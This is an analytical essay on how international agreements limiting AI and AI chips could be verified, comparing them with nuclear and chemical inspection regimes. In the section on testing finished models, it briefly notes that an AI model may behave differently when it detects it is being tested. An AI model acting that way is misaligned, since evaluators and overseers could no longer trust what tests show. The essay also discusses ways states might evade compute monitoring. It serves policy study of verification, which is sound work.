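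The score of 23 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe coded both the technologies and the outcomes, and mixed cases left them room for judgement. They score both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, little integrated in armed forces and widely integrated in the economy. Yet they group chemicals with nuclear technology and put biotechnology in the dead zone. That grouping matches the treaties states signed, since of the chemical and biological treaties, only the chemical one has inspections. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, though their results list no attempt to limit them. The dead zone has only five episodes, so the case for it rests mainly on the details of a few negotiations.

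### Why West Germany could accept inspectors

Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all four attributes, partly based on the declassified American estimates. This contradicts the common claim that the line between them is clear. States could still accept close inspection because the technology is isolated. An inspector who sees everything in an enrichment plant learns how fast the country could make a bomb, but almost nothing about its tanks, aircraft or other industries.

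Vaynman and Volpe's main example is West Germany's reaction to the draft NPT. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on the country's nuclear companies. They did not mention any danger to the rest of its armed forces or economy. They also saw a benefit in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany had no bomb. President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors to ease the commercial worry, according to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix.

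West Germany also worked to reduce what inspectors would see. Engineers at its Karlsruhe research centre argued that the IAEA could follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments at a few "strategic points", without access to the whole plant. The NPT's preamble endorses this principle, and the IAEA's model agreement limits routine inspections to such points. These limits, as well as isolation, made inspection tolerable.

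The exemption for submarine fuel also fits the theory. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix describes nuclear technology as useful only for electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, which leaves out propulsion. A naval reactor is nuclear technology built into a conventional weapon, and inspecting it could reveal how the submarine performs. The safeguards agreements let states withdraw material for these reactors from inspection and keep the details classified.

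Low integration limits the kind of damage that inspection can do, but the damage can still be large. Vaynman and Volpe accept that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose nuclear targets in a war. Iran claims that its enemies used the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks. Whether or not that claim is right, a government that expects air strikes on its nuclear sites will not regard a risk as small because it is confined to those sites.

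### Why the anti-satellite talks failed

In the first decade of the space age, satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. The two countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without agreeing on any inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft began to manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it.

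When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was civilian, but could not work out how to let the Soviet Union check. They had similar doubts about Soviet satellites.

By then, armed forces also increasingly relied on satellites for navigation, targeting and communications, while companies used them in shipping and surveying. A 1984 report to Congress argued that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons could not be verified because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help, but Soviet access to American spacecraft could put sensitive information at "unacceptable risk" and harm civilian uses of space. Explaining the problem also involved sensitive information, and Reagan (1984)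 told Congress in his covering letter that he was therefore sending a classified version separately.

Vaynman and Volpe reject the explanation that the talks failed only because relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The talks had stalled before then, and the same governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June. This argument is persuasive for the 1970s but less so for the 1980s, when Reagan had other reasons to avoid a ban. He was promoting a missile defence programme that might put weapons in space, and the United States successfully tested its own anti-satellite weapon in 1985. His administration told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in a letter since released by the CIA, that formal talks would not be productive until it knew whether the problems had practical solutions. But a government that doesn't want a treaty can easily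 cite verification as the reason, so these documents are better evidence that verification was a problem than that it prevented a treaty.

### Do AI chips belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail. They think any sign of a system's purpose will be deep in its code, so inspectors would have to examine how it works. They expect states to refuse, because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products that even a limited inspection could expose them.

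This forecast is about AI systems, and the theory behind it doesn't directly cover chips. Vaynman and Volpe tested it only on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out components such as microprocessors. In an appendix, they give quick scores to some of the excluded technologies, rating both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they don't count these cases as evidence, because no government had seriously considered limiting the technologies and they think states had little to gain from doing so. That would explain the lack of treaties as well as the theory does.

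The next table extends their attributes to a data centre and compares it with an enrichment plant.

| Attribute | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Physical difference | Same machines, but the uranium they produce has a different enrichment | Same chips, and the product is a file |
| Development | Shared until the state designs a weapon | Largely shared, since an army can adapt a civilian model |
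| Deployment | A hidden or fortified site suggests military use | A classified network suggests military use, but an ordinary account does not |
| Conversion time | Days to months, depending on the uranium in stock | Minutes or hours to load another program |
| Range of uses | Reactor fuel, isotopes, ship propulsion, weapons | Most parts of the economy and the armed forces |
| Cost of another use | High | Low for one more task, high for another large cluster |

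On most rows, data centres look less suited to an inspection agreement than enrichment plants. Size is the main exception. Chips are widespread, but only a few companies and governments can afford clusters of tens of thousands, which are easier to find and count. An agreement limited to such clusters would leave most of the economy uninspected, but developers also keep their most valuable models on them.

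Daley's essay in War on the Rocks, *Proving the Negative*, reaches a similar position by comparing AI with missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and visible from above, while biotechnology is hidden inside ordinary industry, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places frontier compute "uneasily between the cases" because a big cluster is a conspicuous industrial site but may serve scientists, customers, spies and soldiers at once.

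The dead zone is also only a prediction about obstacles to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant to isolate the effect of technology. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible and sometimes leads states to accept intensive verification.

### What a monitor would learn

Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between China and the United States to declare large training runs. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. To check a run's size, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks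 are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training.

A thief could take more from a data centre than from an enrichment plant. If an inspector memorised a centrifuge's design and passed it to a rival, the rival would still have years of engineering to do. A model with 100 billion parameters fits on a small portable drive, and whoever copies it has the finished product.

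A rival can estimate a model's size from even a single reported number. Suppose a developer reports that a conventional training run used 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rival guesses that the developer used between 20 and 170 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb for training compute gives a model of between 100 billion and 290 billion parameters. The developer would reveal much less by stating only that the run stayed below the limit.

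A long series of such statements can still be informative. Daley warns that regular reports could reveal the rhythm of a company's experiments, and that records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The analyst could also store the reports and re-examine them years later with better software, so a government has to consider what its rival might infer in the future.

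Experiments on workload classification support this warning. Tang and colleagues could usually identify a neural network from sensor readings on the chip training it. An inspector who collected such readings only to check whether a chip was training would therefore also have clues about the type of model.

Better analysis helps both inspectors and spies. If the two sides respond by sharing less data, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley's central claim is that these problems interact, so progress on one can make another worse.

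Daley proposes a design requirement called *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. Daley says it is a matter of conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for frontier compute against a hostile state.

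The worry about regular reports is somewhat overstated for the agreement Daley describes. That agreement is meant to warn each side of the other's large training runs, so the two countries would be agreeing to share the timing of those runs, among other things. Satellite images and company announcements already reveal some of that timing. But this argument does not cover model designs, customers' data or the location of military work.

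### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on filtering what inspections reveal, because some proposed treaties would require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A gamma-ray detector can find plutonium through the container wall, but the full measurement may also reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

An *information barrier* puts the detector and a simple computer inside a shielded box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, then shows only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a component from a nuclear weapon. The system checked six properties, including the plutonium's mix of isotopes and how long ago it was purified. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear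 weapons and must not learn how to make them. Their early exercises used a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium.

These projects have shown that the measurement works, but not that rivals would trust it. The warhead's owner must be sure that the box doesn't leak, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. The two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart. But once a box has measured a real warhead, the owner will not let the inspector take it away. The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years on a plan to use barriers for surplus weapons material, and ended the work in 2002 without putting the plan into practice. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

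A barrier for AI would have to do a harder task. The warhead computer compares a few measurements with fixed limits. An AI barrier that replayed a sample of a data centre's work and checked whether it was allowed would need large, frequently updated software, which would give both sides far more places to hide something.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secrets. An inspector shines neutrons through a trusted reference warhead and through the one under inspection. The owner has secretly preloaded the detectors behind each warhead with counts. If 200 neutrons should reach one position, the owner loads that detector with 800; if 700 should reach another, 300. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the final reading contains no picture of the warhead. A fake produces the wrong totals. The inspector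 randomly chooses which loaded detectors go behind which warhead, so the owner can't adjust them to hide a fake. In 2016 the physicists tested the method on blocks of metal, not on a warhead.

Zero-knowledge proofs for computing achieve a similar result with mathematics, and cryptographers have demonstrated them on real models. They are slow for inference, as Cankaya described, and even slower for training. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one round of training for an image-recognition network with ten million parameters. A leading language model may have ten thousand times as many parameters and train for many rounds.

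A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but a rival can still learn from the statements and their timing, so faster proofs would not remove Daley's worry about regular reports. A zero-knowledge proof also does not show that other chips were idle.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area in a chip that keeps its data encrypted and signs a statement of which software it is running. Two governments could agree on a checking program, load it into an enclave and let the developer feed in its secret records. The program would output only whether the work complied.

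This is the technical option closest to everyday use, since cloud companies already sell protected computing on ordinary processors and on Nvidia's AI chips. But it is mainly meant to protect a customer from other users and remote attackers. Under an AI agreement, the party that might cheat owns the building. In October 2025, security researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that needs less than $1,000 of equipment and that a government could certainly carry out. They attached the equipment to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and used the keys to make unprotected work on Nvidia chips look protected.

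Enclaves also require trust in the chip's manufacturer, because they rely on keys that the company installs in the factory. China would have to trust chips made by an American company, or the United States would have to trust chips made by a Chinese one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach and warns that operators may have to replace insecure chips.

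### Equipment under joint control

The two sides could build a small, separate cluster that both have examined and can guard, so that they don't have to rely on the data centre's own chips. The cluster would check evidence from network taps or power sensors against the declared work. Cankaya's sealed computers follow the same principle. According to the RAND paper, such a cluster would be easier to add to existing data centres than new chips would be.

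Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japanese safeguards authorities share an on-site laboratory, so they don't have to send samples abroad. This shows that an inspector and a host country can run sensitive equipment together inside the inspected plant. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because Japan wants the world to believe its declarations and the samples contain no weapon secrets.

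No complete arrangement of this kind exists yet for AI, though its parts do. The RAND paper still lists the trusted cluster, the tamper-proof enclosures, suitable taps and the software that would compare the traffic with a declared job as work to be done. According to the paper, it will probably remain possible to evade methods based on chips or attached devices until engineers make substantial progress. The developer would also face the same dilemma as the owner of a warhead. A cluster that has processed a secret model may still contain traces of it, so the developer would want to destroy the equipment after use, while inspectors would want to examine it for tampering.

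The methods governments could use soonest rely on people. The RAND paper suggests protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies, none of which requires new technology. It proposes narrow, confidential channels for whistleblowers, but methods that rely on people are also the hardest to filter. An engineer who reports a secret training run also knows how the company trains its models and could reveal that too, whereas a monitoring device can be limited to showing a green light.

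## What can an agreement limit if permitted and forbidden use look alike?

What an agreement limits determines what inspectors have to find out. Negotiators could cap the number of chips, allow only approved work, require hardware that does some jobs badly, test finished models and weapons, or forbid certain purposes. Each option burdens lawful users differently and leaves different ways to cheat.

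An imaginary data centre makes the designs easier to compare. A company has declared a site with 100,000 AI chips and uses about 60% of their capacity to run a chatbot that gives customers a billion answers a day. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, the company could switch the whole site to training and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors must observe | Cost to lawful users | Main gap |
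|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Every chip, and any undeclared site | Fewer chips for all work | What the counted chips are doing |
| Work that is not on a list | Everything that runs at a declared site | Approval for each new use | Harmful uses of approved work |
| Hardware suited to forbidden work | Chips, cables and any changes to them | Less flexible equipment | Harmful inference, and training that needs little communication |
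| Finished models or weapons | The model or weapon, and later changes to it | Delays and exposed secrets | Whatever the tests fail to reveal |
| Forbidden purposes | Declarations, and evidence of intent | Reports and occasional inspections | Intent that leaves no trace |

### Counting and capping chips

Arms control agreements have often capped equipment regardless of its use. The New START treaty limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Inspectors counted missiles and warheads without needing to know their targets. This approach suits chips less well than warheads, which are all weapons, because most chips are used for civilian work.

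Counting the chips at a declared site would be fairly easy. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so the records should match the count exactly, as they do for sealed fuel assemblies. If 1,000 of the imaginary site's 100,000 chips were missing, then by the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who checked 230 at random would have a 90% chance of noticing. The company might replace missing chips with dummies, so inspectors would also need to test that each chip they picked worked.

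To check whether 100,000 is the right number, inspectors would need a *chain of custody*, a record of each chip from the factory through every sale, export and repair until someone scraps it. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the American government keep track of sales of American chips. But any record that starts now will miss chips already sold. Inspectors would have to start from each country's own account of its stock, as they did with North Korea's plutonium in 1992, and they would have no equivalent of americium to test it with.

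Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres by how much access they require. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need its permission or depend on rules about the chips.

The chance of finding a hidden site depends heavily on its size. About 2,900 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about four megawatts, no more than many factories use. The 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025 would equip about 150 such sites. A run a hundred times as large would need 290,000 chips and the output of a medium-sized power station, which would be much harder to hide.

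A cap on chips would have to be extremely tight to prevent large training runs. About 800 chips can do 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in a year, and the imaginary site could do more than 100 times as much. Any country with enough chips to serve its citizens would have far more than it needed to cross that threshold. A looser cap could still slow the growth of the very largest models, but it would apply equally to a hospital's chips and an army's. If the imaginary site spent three days on training, inspectors counting its chips would find no violation.

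The right level for a cap is also uncertain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence development, describes many of its numerical thresholds as best guesses. It suggests that such details might belong outside the treaty, since the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. A separate document would be easier to revise as chips improve. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* adds that a deal between China and the United States would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. Without their cooperation, either side could get around a cap by renting chips abroad.

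### Permitting only listed work

If an agreement listed the permitted workloads and forbade the rest, inspectors would only have to confirm that a site's activity matched the list. Power signatures could give them some evidence, and replay could give much better evidence once the equipment exists.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims an operator might have to prove, such as that a cluster is running a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. At the imaginary site, evaluators would test the chatbot on computers that both sides trust and, if it passed, add a hash of its parameters to the list. Inspectors could then replay a random sample of answers to check that they came from the listed model.

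Inspectors would also have to account for the site's spare capacity, which a replay of genuine answers would not cover. Customers use about 60% of the capacity, and the other 40% could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week.

This design would burden lawful users mainly through delays. A company that improved its chatbot every week would need approval every week, or a list loose enough to cover small changes. Many businesses pay to adapt a model to their own documents, which is a kind of training. A university that rented spare chips at night to simulate the weather would need its own entry on the list, and inspectors would need a way to check it. Amodo points out that some verification tools work for several rules while others can check only a single claim, so governments would have to say early which claims matter most to them.

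The list would do little about harmful uses of approved work, such as an army asking the chatbot for help with planning an attack.

Until the tools are ready, the list might have to be nearly empty. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. David disclaims expertise, but the argument is sound for a strict treaty between rivals. It also suggests that companies might pay to finish the tools, since they would earn nothing from their idle chips in the meantime.

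### Making the uses physically different

Governments could try to create a physical difference between permitted and forbidden uses of AI compute by requiring hardware that runs models well for customers but trains them badly. Switching research reactors to low-enriched fuel has similarly made the physical difference between civilian and weapons uses of uranium clearer.

A chip that can only do inference is hard to make, because calculating gradients mostly involves the same multiplications as producing an answer. Designers could give the chip too little memory for efficient training. Building one model's parameters permanently into the circuits would be more reliable, but the owner would then need new chips for every new model.

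Limits on the links between servers would be easier to apply to existing chips. Suppose the imaginary site divides its chips into groups of 64, with fast links inside each group and a link of one gigabit per second to the outside. For a model with 100 billion parameters, sending one full set of gradients over that link would take about 27 minutes, compared with four seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because the link could still carry about 60,000 short text answers a second. A single group of chips training a model alone would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

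Inspectors would check the cables and switches when the company installed them, then seal them and return to look for changes. These checks would be much like those of a nuclear plant's design, and would reveal little about the chatbot or its customers. They would burden companies that now move chips between training and inference as demand changes, and scientists whose simulations also need fast links.

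The limit works only if training requires constant communication. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately and combine their results only once every few hundred rounds. If the groups at the imaginary site communicated once every 500 rounds, the 27-minute delay would add only about three seconds to each round. Inspectors could demand slower links, but a limit low enough to stop such training might begin to affect customers, who also send documents, images and video.

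Reinforcement learning would be even harder to restrict. The groups could generate millions of attempts at programming problems and send them out as text, which an undeclared site could use to train a model. An attack by AI agents would need no training, so this design wouldn't prevent one.

### Testing finished models

An agreement could require tests of AI models instead of limiting the computing used to develop them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which any development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they revealed unacceptable risks.

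American and Chinese ideas about such tests differ over who gets access and when. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with an employee's access, while a model is still in training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but that the binding duties apply to companies offering AI services to the public. Those duties give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development. A company that trained a model purely for its own use, or for an army, might therefore fall outside them.

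Evaluators can easily miss rare behaviour. If the imaginary site's chatbot did something dangerous in one answer out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of revealing it, but customers would encounter it 10,000 times a day. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with malicious software that stays inactive in a test environment until it reaches a real target.

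The company could also swap the tested model for another, so evaluation must be paired with a check on what the site is running. The main drawbacks for lawful users are later releases and the risk that an evaluator steals the model.

### Inspecting weapons

Inspectors have sometimes identified a forbidden weapon by measuring the weapon itself. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, even though the two missiles had identical first stages. They did this by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security, which argues that AI offers no comparable signal.

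In *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) tries to avoid the need for one by asking whether AI could control a particular function of a weapon, such as the decision to fire. An inspection of an armed drone would go roughly as follows.

1. The owner puts secret parts, such as the operating system and navigation software, in a *quarantine zone*. Inspectors don't look inside it, and assume that it contains AI.
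2. The owner puts the firing system in a *verification zone*, where inspectors can examine the hardware and code.
3. Inspectors trace every command that could make the drone fire.
4. If any of those commands can come from the quarantine zone, they treat the drone as one that AI could fire. If all of them come from a human through parts that inspectors can see, the drone passes.

This cleverly limits what inspectors learn, because the owner can keep most of the software secret. But the drone could still use AI to find and recommend targets, and it would pass as long as a person approved each one. If that person approves every recommendation within two seconds, they have very little control.

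The owner could also change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests comparing hashes of the code on later visits and monitoring the faint radio signals that electronics give off as they run. An army might be able to update thousands of drones in minutes, so inspectors would have little warning. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices in sensitive fields to face severe political challenges.

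Weapon inspectors would never visit the imaginary site, so their inspections would not burden its customers. The inspectors would also not learn whether the site had trained the drone's software.

### Forbidding a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose instead of by a list of substances. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, and chlorine is used to purify drinking water. The convention allows these uses but bans filling shells with either chemical.

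Members must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of them. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* at any location in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

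No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. An accusation based on intelligence can reveal the source, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The right to inspect may still discourage cheating, but there is no record from which to judge how well it would work.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a purpose but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale largely from a scientist who defected in 1989. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose companies' secrets.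 Help Net Security attributes the decades-long lack of verification to the number of parties involved, the spread of research skills and the overlap between civilian and military technology. All three apply to AI.

The chemical treaty's test of quantity could help inspectors at a data centre. Suppose the imaginary site's chatbot has 70 billion parameters and each chip completes 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during inference. A billion answers a day, at 500 tokens each, would need only about 8,000 chips, so inspectors would want to know why the company uses 60,000. The company might explain the difference by saying that the chatbot writes about 3,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer. That could well be true, since many models now do this, so the test would expose only very large mismatches unless inspectors could also check the reasoning.

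A challenge inspection would be even less conclusive. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. In that time, the imaginary data centre could do more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, move the model elsewhere and delete its copy. Chemical inspectors can look for residues in soil, and in 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma five years earlier. Inspectors at the data centre would depend on any records that taps or logging chips had made before the accusation.

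Purpose rules burden lawful users least. The imaginary company would file declarations and might never see an inspector. But declarations alone are weak evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, states that self-reporting by developers does not replace external verification.

A government that used an AI model to develop a nerve agent would already violate the chemical treaty's ban on developing chemical weapons, whatever chips it used. But the OPCW has little power to look for such work. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the organisation has 193 member states and a verification system backed by international law, but cannot compel a private company to submit its model tests for review.

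### Evidence that does not come from the chips

Negotiators could combine these designs, and inspectors could use several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND working paper, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared models and outputs come from the declared work? Do the models, data and code have the required properties? Has the operator accounted for all the computing at known data centres? Are there hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips?

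The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle help answer all four questions.

| Layer | Does it read use from hardware? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Yes | Both sides must trust the chips' design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Yes | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors, with replay on trusted chips | Yes | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems |
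| Whistleblower programmes | No | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | No | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Not necessarily, though it can include hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to check |

The last three could detect a forbidden purpose that left no trace in the hardware, just as the Soviet defector exposed a programme that no treaty inspector had seen. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87%, but with 20 people it falls to 18%. A government could therefore improve its odds of keeping the run secret by involving fewer people, which will become easier as AI systems do more of the engineering.

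The RAND paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which tend to involve many people. Whistleblowers might therefore be most useful for the projects an agreement would be meant to limit. But the example assumes that staff report independently and have somewhere safe to go. In a country that punishes whistleblowers' families, the chance that any one person reports may be close to zero.

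Using public information also doesn't require reading hardware. Krawec rated the AI counterparts of her 24 IAEA tools on technical, institutional and political difficulty and on how soon each could work, and she describes three of the ratings in detail.

- **High feasibility:** a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which searches automatically for relevant news, papers and company announcements and updates twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. A version for AI might also collect patents and chip shipping data.
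- **Medium feasibility:** voluntary reports by developers on matters such as computing use, safety tests and known misuse. Companies already publish some of this when they release a model.
- **Low feasibility for now:** the compulsory inventory of a data centre's hardware.

Her ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, not how much it would prove. Independent researchers could build the database without any government's permission, but it probably couldn't show whether the imaginary site had spent three days on training. The inventory, which she rates lowest, is the only one of the three that could support a cap. Krawec's broader lesson from the IAEA is to compare information from different sources. If shipping data showed 120,000 chips going to a site that had declared 100,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 20,000.

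### What governments and experts proposed in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for limiting military AI. Both take part in a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

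The headline's phrase "nuclear-style safeguards" could mislead readers who think of the IAEA. The proposals cover what AI systems may do and how governments should communicate in a crisis, and as reported they include no chip counts or visits to data centres. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A hotline can also fail. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

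Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the two agreed to similar measures when Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. They announced a regular dialogue on AI and, according to the American account, a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as voluntary confidence-building measures with no means of verification or enforcement. IFP had suggested in August that the American government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures as well.

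Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, took up that question in November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that inspectors can check, and three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They consider the mechanisms unevenly developed and call for more research and testing. This work is more modest than a treaty, but governments would need it for almost any of the designs.

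*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes limits of any kind, starting from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. If AI does have that potential, each government has a strong reason to refuse limits on its own AI and an equally strong reason to want them on its rival's. A deal would then require much better evidence of compliance than a hotline can provide.

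Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be more achievable than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. They would also be among the hardest to inspect. To confirm that AI could not launch a nuclear weapon, Mittelsteadt's inspectors would have to trace the launch order through a rival's command system, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that. But the United States and China both said in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch. They can accept that limit with little verification because neither has much to gain from breaking it. The same is not true of a limit on training more capable models.
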